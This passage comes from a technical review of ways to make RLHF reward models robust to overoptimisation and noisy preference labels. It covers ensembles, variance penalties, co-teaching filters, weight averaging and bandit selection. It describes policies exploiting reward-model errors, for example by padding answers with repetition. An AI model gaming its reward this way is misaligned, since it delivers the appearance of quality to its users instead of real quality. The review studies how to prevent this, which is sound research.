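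For simplicity, they also set $\beta$ equal to the strength of the KL penalty, which would remove the need to tune $\lambda$. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that worked well for Coste and colleagues, the formula gives $\lambda = 50$, a hundred times the value that performed best in their best-of-n tests. Hahami and colleagues allow $\beta$ and the KL strength to differ, and they suggest that a tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances.

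### The test with a quarter of the labels flipped

In 2023, Coste and colleagues published the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. Their policy, with 1.4 billion parameters, wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters marked the better response in each pair. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the dataset. They trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble combined five models of the same size, which were trained on identical data and differed only in their random seeds.

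In best-of-n sampling with clean labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty each raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average for a single reward model, and none overoptimised. With flipped labels the gain grew to about 75%, partly because single models did much worse. The mean now overoptimised, with its gold score beginning to fall before $n$ reached 12,500. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no such decline.

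The table shows how often the gold reward model scored an ensemble's final response higher than a single reward model's, with 25% of labels flipped and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Method and size of reward models | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
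| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, averaging alone brought most of the improvement, and the penalty added 0.4 to 3.6 points. Taking the minimum did about as well, with 58.3% for the 44-million-parameter models. In PPO, the penalty added 7 to 8 points. PPO can push a policy towards responses it would almost never have produced at the start, which gives it more chances to exploit one ensemble member's mistakes.

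Changes in disagreement during PPO fit this explanation. With flipped labels, the variance among the members rose about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty, even at $\lambda = 0.1$. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving towards responses that some members rated much higher than others did.

Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that much of the improvement was lost. With flipped labels, the mean reached its best final score with a KL penalty of 0.1. The main PPO comparison used three random seeds, but most of the others used only one.

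In one example of reward exploitation, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle. It named the right one, then repeatedly called it a major hub. The researchers took such repetition as a sign that the reward model had learned to favour longer answers.

Coste and colleagues also flipped 35% of the labels for the 44-million-parameter models, and the ensembles kept their advantage in both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Extending PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps did not cause a late collapse. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five, and both usually did better than ensembles of three. The researchers called for tests on other datasets and with larger language models.

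### Five members with the same wrong labels

All five ensemble members were trained on the same set of about 11,500 flipped labels. If they learned the same errors from those labels, they would all overrate the same responses. Neither taking the minimum nor penalising disagreement would detect this, because even the lowest score would be too high and the members would disagree little.

Disagreement between reward models measures only the part of their error that averaging already reduces. If the models' errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the expected sample variance of their scores on one response is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which leaves out the shared part, $\sigma^2\rho$. In the panel of four reward models that Afrin and Shihab studied, the correlation was about 0.56, so disagreement would reflect less than half of the error variance.

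Caution probably helped partly because random flips follow no pattern. A reward model cannot learn a general rule from them, so it fits them in ways that depend on its seed. In the experiment, the ensemble members disagreed much more at the start of PPO when their training labels included flips, which suggests that they had fitted the wrong labels differently. Disagreement may also indicate shared errors if both grow on responses unlike the training data.

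Human errors often follow a pattern, so random flips of 25% of the labels may be an easier test for an ensemble than the same amount of real annotator error. Removing suspect pairs before training, such as those with high loss, deals with bad labels directly instead of relying on the ensemble's members to disagree about them.

Evidence is mixed on whether disagreement between reward models predicts their errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving trained reward models on random resamples of the data. The models' uncertainty estimates were only weakly related to their errors, which Gleave and Irving attributed partly to having fine-tuned every reward model from the same language model. *RewardUQ* found that the best way to estimate uncertainty varied from case to case, but it assessed only the estimates and did not train policies with them.

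### What caution can cost

If the members' errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large on every response, the members disagree only by chance. The mean then contains all the information about quality in the scores, and a cautious rule only adds noise. Suppose again that one response is better than another by 0.5 and that each score's error has a standard deviation of 1. A single model picks the worse response about 36% of the time, the mean of five models 21% and the minimum of five 30%. Using the minimum therefore loses more than half the benefit of the four extra models.

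Cautious ways of combining scores help when scores are less reliable on some responses than on others. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and two responses both have an average score of 2, but the noise in that average has a variance of 0.2 for the first response and 1 for the second. By the formula Gao and colleagues used for random error, the first response has an expected quality of $2/1.2 = 1.67$ and the second only $2/2 = 1$. The mean treats the two as equal, while a disagreement penalty can separate them if the ensemble members disagree more about the second.

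The right amount of caution also depends on how strongly training optimizes the policy against the reward. Hahami and colleagues argue that the mean is nearly optimal under a strong KL penalty, and that the minimum suits cases where the reward model could be wrong by almost any amount. Averaging the members' parameters rules out both the minimum and a disagreement penalty, because the merged model gives only one score.

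### Mixing the usual reward with the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, consider the pure minimum too cautious. It tends to produce mediocre results everywhere, and it depends on how well the members cover the plausible rewards. They instead train the policy on a mixture:

$$J = c\,J_{\text{nominal}} + (1-c)\,J_{\text{worst}}$$

The first term is the policy's expected reward under the best available reward model, and the second is its expected reward under the least favourable one. Setting $c = 1$ gives ordinary RLHF with a single reward, and $c = 0$ leaves only the worst-case term.

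Their reward model is a Llama-3 network with 8 billion parameters and five output heads. Each head outputs a score and a standard deviation, which is meant to show how reliable the score is. For each response, the nominal reward is the score from the head with the smallest standard deviation, and the worst case is the lowest of the five scores.

After 200 PPO steps, the policies trained with $c = 0.4$ and $c = 0.6$ were on average 0.99% and 1.40% more accurate than the policy trained on the nominal reward alone. After 800 steps, they were 2.42% and 2.03% more accurate, so caution helped more as training went on. The nominal-reward policy got worse between steps 200 and 800 on some tests, including the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The evaluation used 16 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, and did not measure human preference directly.

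That comparison uses a single nominal reward as its baseline, so it cannot separate the effects of caution and of using five heads. Yan and colleagues came closer to separating them when they trained policies on the minimum, mean and maximum of the heads' scores. The minimum beat the maximum on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and the mean fell between them. The mean also tended to reduce performance late in training, and the mixture with $c = 0.6$ did better than the mean on most of the benchmarks where PPO had a clear effect.

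They explain the result by an asymmetry between rewards that are too low and rewards that are too high. A prompt usually has many good responses, so if the reward for one is too low, the policy can still find another. But a reward that is too high keeps pushing the policy in a bad direction.

They also tested pure noise as the reward, drawing each head's score at random from a normal distribution. After 200 steps, the policy trained on one random score had lost the most ability, the policy trained on the minimum of the heads' scores had lost less, and a control with constant rewards had lost the least. This supports combining scores but does not favour the minimum over the mean. The mean of five such scores has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.67 for their minimum, so it would be even closer to a constant reward.

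### Letting disagreement hold back the policy

Variance-aware policy optimisation leaves the score unchanged and uses disagreement to adjust the KL penalty. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, multiply the penalty on each response by the variance of its scores, $\sigma^2(x,y)$. In the ideal case, the trained policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\bar R(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right)$$

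If two responses both have a mean score of 2 and $\beta = 1$, the one with a variance of 0.5 gets a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, and the one with a variance of 2 gets $e^1$, or about 2.7. The policy therefore moves readily towards responses that the members consistently score highly and stays near its starting point on the rest. The factors also depend on where the scores have their zero point, so adding 1 to both mean scores raises the ratio between the factors from about 20 to about 90.

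In theory, holding a policy back in proportion to variance lowers the risk that training makes it worse. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that, if score errors are normal and independent across responses, such a policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to end up below its starting quality. The proof uses a squared distance between policies in place of the KL divergence. In a simulation with three possible responses, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that ignoring the variance left the policy worse than its starting point in 39% of runs, compared with 0.15% when they used it.

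In the first test on a language model, variance-aware training gave up most of the average improvement. Banerjee and Gopalan trained ten output heads on a frozen network of about 2 billion parameters and used them to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. A larger reward model scored the results. The starting policy scored 0.19. Ordinary PPO raised the average to 0.34, and the variance-aware version raised it to only 0.22, a fifth of the gain. Scores varied less between policies trained with the variance-aware version, with a variance of 0.012 instead of 0.06. But if the scores were normally distributed, those policies were still more likely to end up worse than the starting policy, with about 39% falling below 0.19 compared with 27% of the ordinary ones.

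The 2025 study repeated the GPT-2 test with 80 policies of each kind. The cautious policies averaged 0.34 and the ordinary ones 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5% of the cautious policies scored below the starting policy, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. The disadvantage of caution in the first test may therefore have come from that test's settings or its smaller number of runs.

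Banerjee and colleagues also trained larger policies, including Mistral-7B, but without an ensemble. A prompted language model gave each response a range of possible scores, and the researchers drew the reward at random from that range and treated its midpoint as the true score. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the share of Mistral policies that ended up below the starting point fell from 36% to 7%. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it fell only from 48% to 41%. Average quality stayed the same with both judges. This design tests random score noise of known size, but not wrong labels or errors that a judge makes consistently.

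It does confirm that the benefit of caution depends on some responses being noisier than others. When the researchers narrowed the scoring scale for the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B policy from 1–100 to 1–10, uncertainty differed less between responses. Ordinary policies varied 4.5 times as much as cautious ones on the wide scale, but only 1.8 times as much on the narrow one.

### Newer alternatives to ensemble disagreement

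Recent methods try to find unreliable scores with a single reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to ensembles: all members may overrate the same unfamiliar response, and general caution also lowers the rewards of responses that the models score accurately. Their method, BSPO, looks for tokens (the small units of text that a language model writes) that would not have appeared at that point in the preference data. The reward model agreed with the gold reward model on 75.9% of comparisons for responses without such tokens and 58.1% for responses with them. BSPO penalises only the unfamiliar tokens, so familiar responses keep their full reward.

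Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the way many current algorithms use scores. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An error does the most harm when it puts a response on the wrong side of the average. For each response $j$, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's output layer that would move it across:

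$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

Here $A_j$ is the response's score minus the group's average, $h_j$ is the list of features that the reward model extracts from the response, and $\bar h$ is the average of those lists. If two responses score equally far above the average but one has features five times as far from the group's average, a change one-fifth as large can flip the sign of that response's $A_j$. Training gives such responses less weight.

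Ono and colleagues tested this method on summarisation and instruction-following with Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies. In most settings, it had the highest win rate under a gold reward model, ahead of an ensemble with a variance penalty and several other methods. It also doesn't require training or running extra reward models. But its measure covers only changes to the output layer, so it can miss mistakes in the features, as can an ensemble of heads on one network.

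## Keeping wrong labels out of the reward models

Disagreement penalties act on the scores of reward models that have already learned from wrong labels. Some other methods try to find those labels during training. Most use the loss on each preference pair, because a network usually fits correct labels before it memorises wrong ones.

### Why correct labels come first

A large neural network can memorise labels that follow no pattern. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how image classifiers learn real and random labels. They trained a network 100 times from different starting values, for one pass through the data each time. With real labels, the network classified many images consistently right or wrong across runs, which suggests that every run learned the same simple patterns. With random data, the images differed much less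 in difficulty. Networks could still fit such data, but took longer.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) traces the same effect to the gradients. Even in a simple linear model, correct labels dominate the gradients early in training and wrong labels dominate later.

Suppose a reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on 100 preference pairs, each with a clear answer and a muddled one, and 25 of the labels are reversed. At the start, the reward gap is zero and every pair has a gradient of 0.5. The 75 correct pairs outweigh the 25 reversed ones, so the model learns to prefer clear answers. The gap stops growing at about 1.1, where the gradients from the two groups cancel. At that point a correct pair has a loss of 0.29 and a gradient of 0.25, while a reversed pair has a loss of 1.39 and a gradient of 0.75.

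The model can't lower the loss any further by learning the shared pattern, but it can by memorising quirks of individual pairs, such as an unusual word that occurs in only one response. Each reversed pair now affects the training update three times as strongly as a correct one, so the model mostly memorises wrong labels. Once it has memorised them, their loss is low too and no longer helps identify them.

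*ChronoSelect* (2025) states the small-loss hypothesis that examples whose loss stays small throughout training are very likely to have correct labels. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) found that an example's mean loss over many training passes identified clean labels more precisely than its loss on the current pass.

### When the loss misleads

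A high loss can also mean that a pair is difficult. If two responses are almost equally good, a well-calibrated model gives each about a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is about 0.69 whichever label is right. A filter that removes such pairs also removes the examples that teach fine distinctions. The loss can be even higher for correct labels that are exceptions to a general rule. For example, a model that has learned to favour long answers will have a high loss on a pair where the short answer is better.

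Systematic mislabelling can give wrong labels a lower loss than correct ones. Suppose annotators choose a flattering response over an accurate one 70% of the time. The model learns to score the flattering response about 0.85 higher, so the wrong labels have a loss of 0.36 and the correct ones 1.20. A filter that removes high-loss labels would then discard the correct ones first and leave the reward model more biased than before.

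Reward models seem to learn shortcuts of this kind. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping samples of human preferences. Each pair of responses was in 20 of the samples, so they could compare the model's confidence in each label with and without training on it. In one of their two datasets, the responses came from 21 language models, and the reward model learned which of them usually won. When people preferred a response from a usually weaker model, the reward model did much worse on that pair unless it had seen it in training. A loss-based filter may therefore flag such a label as an error even when it is correct.

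Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the model mostly memorised easy pairs, where people had a strong preference, rather than difficult ones. Training widened the reward gaps on those pairs without teaching the model to recognise similar cases it hadn't seen. Low loss on a pair therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has learned anything general from it.

Human errors are also harder to filter than random flips because networks memorise them more easily. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found this by comparing real annotation mistakes on images with artificial ones at the same rate. People tended to err on misleading or ambiguous images. The study of the small-loss criterion found that losses were not comparable across image classes when errors fell mainly on some classes, so it ranked losses within each class. The equivalent for reward models might be to rank losses on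 coding questions and casual conversation separately.

Some newer methods allow for patterns in the errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flipped label vary from pair to pair, whereas older corrections assume one noise rate for the whole dataset. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests its method on random flips and on flips that depend on response length, which make the labels favour shorter answers. The experiments on collaborative training and weight averaging below mostly use random flips, the case in which the loss is most informative.

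### Ten reward models vote on the labels

An ensemble of reward models can also help find suspect labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF preference pairs in different orders. For each pair, they averaged the ten differences between the chosen response's score and the rejected response's score, and called this average the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of pairs, which means the ensemble's average score was higher for the rejected response, even though every model had trained on those labels.

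To check the result, they used GPT-4 to label a validation set, sorted the pairs by preference strength and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched 95.6% of the human labels in the strongest group, 54.4% where strength was near zero and only 16.4% in the weakest group. Flipping every human label in the weakest group would therefore have raised agreement to 83.6%, while flipping those near zero would have lowered it to 45.6%.

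Wang, Zheng and colleagues also ordered the data by preference strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the bottom two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Flipping the labels in the bottom two tenths made those pairs useful. The strongest tenth did not give the best model, because the loss fell quickly to zero while the model learned superficial patterns. Softer labels, which train the model toward high confidence instead of certainty, helped with that tenth.

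The spread of the ten gaps was a poor guide to which labels were wrong, because it was large both for the pairs the ensemble contradicted most strongly and for those it supported most strongly. A high mean could distinguish the two groups.

Reward models trained on the corrected or softened labels made PPO more stable, even without a KL penalty. In GPT-4-turbo's evaluations, the resulting policies were much better on harmful prompts, but improved less on ordinary requests. These comparisons used one reward model at a time, so they don't show how much the cleaner labels would improve an average of several. The method also takes a lot of compute because it trains ten models just to inspect the data, and those models may have memorised some of the errors before they are used to check the labels.

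### Two reward models choose each other's data

Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM) filters the labels during training instead. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) first measured the loss on each HH-RLHF pair over several passes through the data. The high-loss pairs included some clear errors. In one, a user asked where to hide evidence, and a response with suggestions was labelled better than a refusal.

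They then trained one reward model on the low-loss half of the data and another on the high-loss half, and used each to train a policy. On helpfulness prompts, the policy from the low-loss half won 40.7% of comparisons and lost 21.6%, the policy from the high-loss half won 20.3% and lost 30.0%, and a policy based on all the data won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. Half the labels are unlikely to be wrong, so the high-loss half probably also contained many correct but difficult pairs.

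CRM trains two reward models, A and B, as follows:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, one model ranks all the pairs by the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Training begins with the widest gaps, which are the easiest pairs.
2. For each batch, A and B both calculate the loss on every pair.
3. Each model selects the pairs with the lowest loss. With a filter rate of 20%, it keeps about 51 pairs from a batch of 64.
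4. A updates its parameters on the pairs that B selected, and B updates on the pairs that A selected.
5. After training, the researchers keep whichever model does better on held-out data and discard the other.

The exchange in step 4 is meant to prevent confirmation bias and comes from *Co-teaching* (2018), a method for training classifiers on very noisy labels. If A has started to memorise a wrong label, its loss on that pair is low, so A would keep selecting the pair and learn the error more thoroughly. If B hasn't made the same mistake, its loss on the pair is still high, so it leaves the pair out of A's next update. Like score averaging, this works only if the models make different mistakes. If both have learned to reward flattery, each will keep flattering examples in the other's updates.

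The models also have to be reasonably accurate before they can judge labels. The original co-teaching method kept every example at first, then gradually kept fewer. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) found it more stable to finish ordinary training of both networks before fine-tuning them with co-teaching. CRM uses an easy-to-hard curriculum to keep the two models at a similar level.

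The curriculum fits awkwardly with the filter. A wide gap means a low loss, so sorting by gap puts the suspect pairs in the last batches. Because the filter removes a fixed share of each batch, it drops some early pairs that are probably fine and keeps most of the late ones, where wrong labels should be concentrated.

### What the exchange gained

The main tests used reward models with 3 billion parameters, three preference datasets, and random flips of 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels. The filter removed 20% of the pairs at the two lower flip rates and 30% at the highest. At 40% flips, even a filter that removed only wrong labels would have left about one in seven of the remaining pairs mislabeled.

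The table gives accuracy on RewardBench after training on HH-RLHF. "Flipped" refers only to the labels the researchers reversed, so the 0% column still includes the dataset's original errors.

| Training method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 66.53% | 65.78% | 64.42% |
| Ensemble of two ordinary models | 68.79% | Not reported | Not reported |
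| One model, filtering by its own loss | 71.24% | 70.39% | 67.56% |
| One model, curriculum without a filter | 73.72% | 72.62% | 71.50% |
| Two models, exchange without the curriculum | 75.06% | 74.11% | 72.25% |
| CRM | 77.63% | 76.19% | 74.36% |

CRM beat an ordinary model by 9.9 points when 40% of labels were flipped, and by more, 11.1 points, when none were. Most of the improvement came from the curriculum, which presents the pairs from easy to hard. On its own, with every pair kept, the curriculum gained about 7 points at every noise level, and the exchange added another 3 to 4. Filtering by a model's own loss did worse than the curriculum with no filter, which fits the worry about confirmation bias.

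The gain was also uneven across tasks. With 40% of labels flipped, CRM raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from the ordinary model's 72.5% to 86.2%, but lowered it from 44.1% to 34.9% on difficult chat comparisons and from 71.2% to 68.9% on safety. An equal average of the benchmark's four categories would give 67.3% for the ordinary model and 68.8% for CRM. The drop on difficult chat would be expected if the filter had removed hard but correct pairs, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

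CRM also helped on other tests, but by less. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, it gained 4.3 points with no added flips and 1.1 points with 40%. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences between responses, the gains were 2.2 and 1.3 points. The largest improvement under added noise came with Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset. Flipping 40% of its labels reduced an ordinary model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.9% to 60.6%, while CRM reached 69.4%. The gain for UltraFeedback at 40% flips is uncertain because the ordinary model's reported results are identical in every category to its HH-RLHF results with no flips, probably due to a copying error.

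The losses of a single ordinary model trained on all the data identified flipped labels nearly as well as CRM's. With 40% of labels flipped, 83% of the pairs in CRM's highest-loss 40% had wrong labels, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 40% for a random selection. Removing the highest-loss 40% would leave wrong labels on about 11% of the remaining data with CRM's losses, and 15% with the ordinary model's.

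The right filter rate is hard to know in advance. With 40% of labels flipped, removing 30% of each batch gave 74.4% accuracy on RewardBench, while removing 10% or 40% gave about 69.8%. Zhang, Jing and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate the noise rate. In their results, however, the best filter rate did not closely follow the share of flipped labels. It was 20% with no added flips, and 30% with either 20% or 40% flipped.

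The ensemble in the table consists of two reward models that are trained independently and combined only when scoring responses. This is close to a score-averaged ensemble, but the researchers do not specify how they combined the scores. They tested the ensemble only without added flips, so the results can't be used to compare CRM with averaging as label noise increases. Without flips, the weaker of the two CRM models scored 76.4% and the ensemble scored 68.8%. On the helpfulness part of RMB, another reward-model benchmark, the ensemble scored 70.4%, between the two CRM models' 70.3% and 71.3%.

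CRM also used the curriculum in this comparison, but the ensemble did not. A single model trained with the curriculum already beat the ensemble by almost 5 points. A fairer test would train both members of an ordinary ensemble from easy to hard, then average their scores.

CRM trains two models but needs only one of them to score responses afterwards, whereas a score-averaged ensemble needs all of its models. Training two 3-billion-parameter models took 2.2 times as long as training one and used twice the memory.

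The exchange also works with DPO, where two policies choose pairs for each other. Across three tasks and three noise levels, the CRM policies averaged a win rate of 76.3%, counting a tie as half a win. The best alternative, a version of DPO that corrects for an assumed noise rate, averaged 71.6%.

### Three reward models and a robot arm

*TREND* (Huang, Levy et al., 2025) extended the exchange to three reward models for simulated robot arms. Each preference pair consists of two short clips of the robot's behaviour. The first model selects low-loss pairs for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. Each keeps 60% of the pairs. The models start from different parameters and see the data in different orders to keep them from becoming identical.

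The policy also learns by imitating one to three expert demonstrations. With 40% of labels flipped on a button-pressing task, ordinary training failed completely. The three-way exchange raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. Much of TREND's main result therefore depends on a small amount of reliable data from another source.

TREND's main baseline, PEBBLE, also used an ensemble of three reward models but had no filter. Comparing the two shows more clearly what filtering adds to an ensemble than the CRM comparison does, although Huang and colleagues do not describe how the baseline combined its models' scores. On a hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, having the models choose training pairs for each other raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%. Letting each model choose its own pairs worked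 less well, but still better than no filter.

TREND also coped with some errors that did not come from random flips. When Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled pairs for a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong, yet TREND succeeded about 90% of the time. The same training without the exchange succeeded about 40% of the time with one demonstration. On the other two tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and TREND struggled too. When half the labels are wrong, correct labels are no longer the majority, so low loss does not identify them.

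### Averaging parameters to forget wrong labels

Weight Averaged Reward Models (WARM) use no training signal and keep every preference pair. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train several reward models from the same pre-trained network, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout settings, and then average their parameters:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i$$

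The result is a single network, so scoring a response takes no more compute than it would with one member. Averaging works because the shared pre-training keeps the fine-tuned models close enough in parameter space that the points between them are good models too. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model.

Ramé and colleagues argue that this suppresses memorised labels in a way that score averaging cannot. Their simplified reward model has two layers. The first detects features of a response, and the second gives each detected feature a weight. Suppose a training run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. If it does, both layers use the feature, and if it doesn't, neither does. Over many runs, the feature's influence is

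$$\text{score averaging: } p_j, \qquad \text{weight averaging: } p_j \times p_j = p_j^2$$

Score averaging multiplies the two layers inside each model and then takes the mean, so a feature that a fraction $p_j$ of the models learned has an influence of $p_j$. Weight averaging multiplies each layer by $p_j$ before combining them, which reduces the influence to $p_j^2$. A general feature that 90% of runs learn has an influence of 0.9 under score averaging and 0.81 under weight averaging, while a quirk that 10% of runs learn drops from 0.1 to 0.01.

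Suppose every model trained on a mislabelled pair learns a real feature that favours the better response by 1, but also memorises the wrong label through a quirk of its own that favours the worse response by 2. Each model then scores the worse response higher by 1, and so does the average of their scores, however many models there are. Averaging the parameters of $k$ models instead shrinks each quirk's effect to $2/k^2$, and the total effect of all $k$ quirks to $2/k$. The better response then leads by $1 - 2/k$, so the responses tie with two models, and the merged model ranks them correctly with three or more.

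This argument assumes that features don't overlap and that different runs memorise through different quirks. If every run learns the same shortcut, $p_j$ is 1 and neither kind of averaging weakens it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM will probably reproduce a preference for long summaries if all its members share it.

To test the idea, they trained pairs of reward models on a summarisation task with 25% of the training labels swapped, then compared the two ways of averaging on four sets of preference pairs. The ranges below cover the plotted results for one pair of models, including different mixtures of the two.

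| Preference pairs | Approximate accuracy | Better at matching the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45–49% | Score averaging |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89–90% | Score averaging, slightly |
| New pairs similar to the training data | 77–78% | Weight averaging, slightly |
| New pairs from other language models | 71–72% | Weight averaging |

High accuracy in the first row is bad because it means the model reproduced the wrong labels. As the theory predicts, weight averaging reproduced fewer of them and did better on new data, though the plotted advantage there was less than about one percentage point. The experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for a large gain in accuracy.

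The differences mattered more once the researchers optimised policies. They trained summarisation policies by reinforcement learning, using reward models trained with 25% of labels swapped, and scored the results with a larger reward model. WARM with two members reached higher scores than a two-member score average, and WARM with six did better still. The ranking was the same in best-of-n sampling. WARM's best-known result, a 79.4% win rate, comes from a comparison with the best single reward model on clean labels, so it provides little evidence about label noise or score averaging.

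For computational reasons, the score-averaged ensemble never had more than two members. Comparing it with six merged models is fair in terms of scoring compute, since the merged network needs only one pass, but it doesn't show how six averaged scores would have performed. The five-member ensembles of Coste and colleagues gained a lot from averaging with the same share of flipped labels, even though optimising the mean score eventually led to overoptimisation. Score averaging can evidently reduce the damage from wrong labels without removing what the members have memorised.

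### Adding these methods to an average

Filtering and averaging reduce different parts of the error. Averaging four reward models whose errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5 leaves an error variance of 0.625, of which 0.5 is shared error. If cleaner labels halved the shared error and left the rest unchanged, the variance after averaging would be 0.375.

A developer could get this benefit by cleaning the data with votes or an exchange, then averaging new reward models trained on what remains. With CRM, a simpler option would be to keep both models and average their scores. That might help less than expected, because models that choose each other's training data could become more alike. Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested their two models separately and did not report the accuracy of the averaged scores.

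WARM is harder to combine with score averaging because it produces one score instead of several. A developer could train several groups of models, merge each group and average the merged models' scores, so the groups could start from different pre-trained networks. Cleaning the labels first would work with either kind of averaging, and would help most with errors that every model would otherwise learn in the same way.

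## Choosing and weighting reward models by the policy's training loss

Filtering labels and merging parameters only help developers who train their own reward models. Many developers download finished ones and can only decide how much each should count while the policy trains. They can average the models' scores and change the weights after every batch, or use one model at a time, chosen by a bandit algorithm. Both approaches need a measure of how well each reward model is doing. Human labels for the policy's newest responses are rarely available, so the main methods use the policy's training loss.

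### An average whose weights move

The multiplicative weights method starts with equal weights. After each batch, it gives every reward model a cost $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and shrinks that model's weight accordingly:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i(1-\eta c_i)}{\sum_j w_j(1-\eta c_j)}$$

The learning rate $\eta$, at most 0.5 in the standard analysis, sets how fast the weights change. Dividing by the sum keeps their total at 1. The table tracks three reward models over three batches with $\eta = 0.5$.

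| Batch | Costs of A, B and C | Weights of A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 | 40.9%, 36.4%, 22.7% |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 | 48.5%, 33.5%, 18.0% |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.2, 1.0 | 49.8%, 38.7%, 11.5% |

Suppose A and B now score one response 0.5 higher than another, while C scores it 1.2 lower. Equal weights would give a gap of −0.07, so the label would match C's preference even though A and B both favor the other response. The new weights give a gap of +0.30, so the label matches A and B.

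With a well-chosen learning rate, $k$ models and $T$ batches, the method guarantees that the weighted average's total loss exceeds that of the best single model by at most $2\sqrt{T \ln k}$. For four models and 1,000 batches, that is about 0.07 per batch, even if the losses follow no pattern. The guarantee applies to the quality of the labels only if the loss measures that quality.

The weights can also become very unequal. If the policy's loss is 0.4 with reward model A and 0.5 with reward model B on each of 100 batches, a learning rate of 0.5 leaves A with about 635 times B's weight. The ensemble is then nearly a single model and no longer cancels independent errors.

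Nguyen and colleagues used this method for "Online RM Ensemble", one of the baselines they compared with LASeR. They cite a 2012 survey of the method by Arora, Hazan and Kale but do not say which loss or learning rate they used.

The unspecified cost matters because the method needs a separate cost for each reward model, but each training batch produces one policy loss for the whole ensemble. A developer could calculate separate losses by relabelling each pair according to each reward model's preference. If the policy's scaled margin in favour of one response is 1, a reward model that also prefers that response gets a DPO loss of 0.31, and one that prefers the other gets 1.31. This takes little extra compute, since all the models have already scored the responses, but it penalises a model for disagreeing with the policy. The cost could equally have been disagreement with the ensemble's average,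 or errors on pairs with known labels. These choices would favour different reward models, so the baseline's results can't be attributed to any particular training signal.

### LASeR picks one reward model per batch

LASeR avoids combining scores altogether. For each batch it works as follows:

1. The policy reads 16 prompts. LASeR takes the policy's embedding of each prompt's last token, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the prompt, and averages the 16 lists into one context vector $c$.
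2. A bandit algorithm called LinUCB uses this vector to pick one reward model.
3. The chosen reward model labels pairs of the policy's responses, as in ordinary iterative DPO.
4. The policy trains on these pairs by DPO. On reasoning tasks, the loss includes a second term, the negative log-likelihood of the winning response divided by its length.
5. LASeR takes the loss after this training step, reverses its sign and rescales it. The result is the bandit's reward for having picked that model.

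The "bandit reward" in step 5 measures how well the choice of reward model turned out. It is separate from the scores that reward models give to responses.

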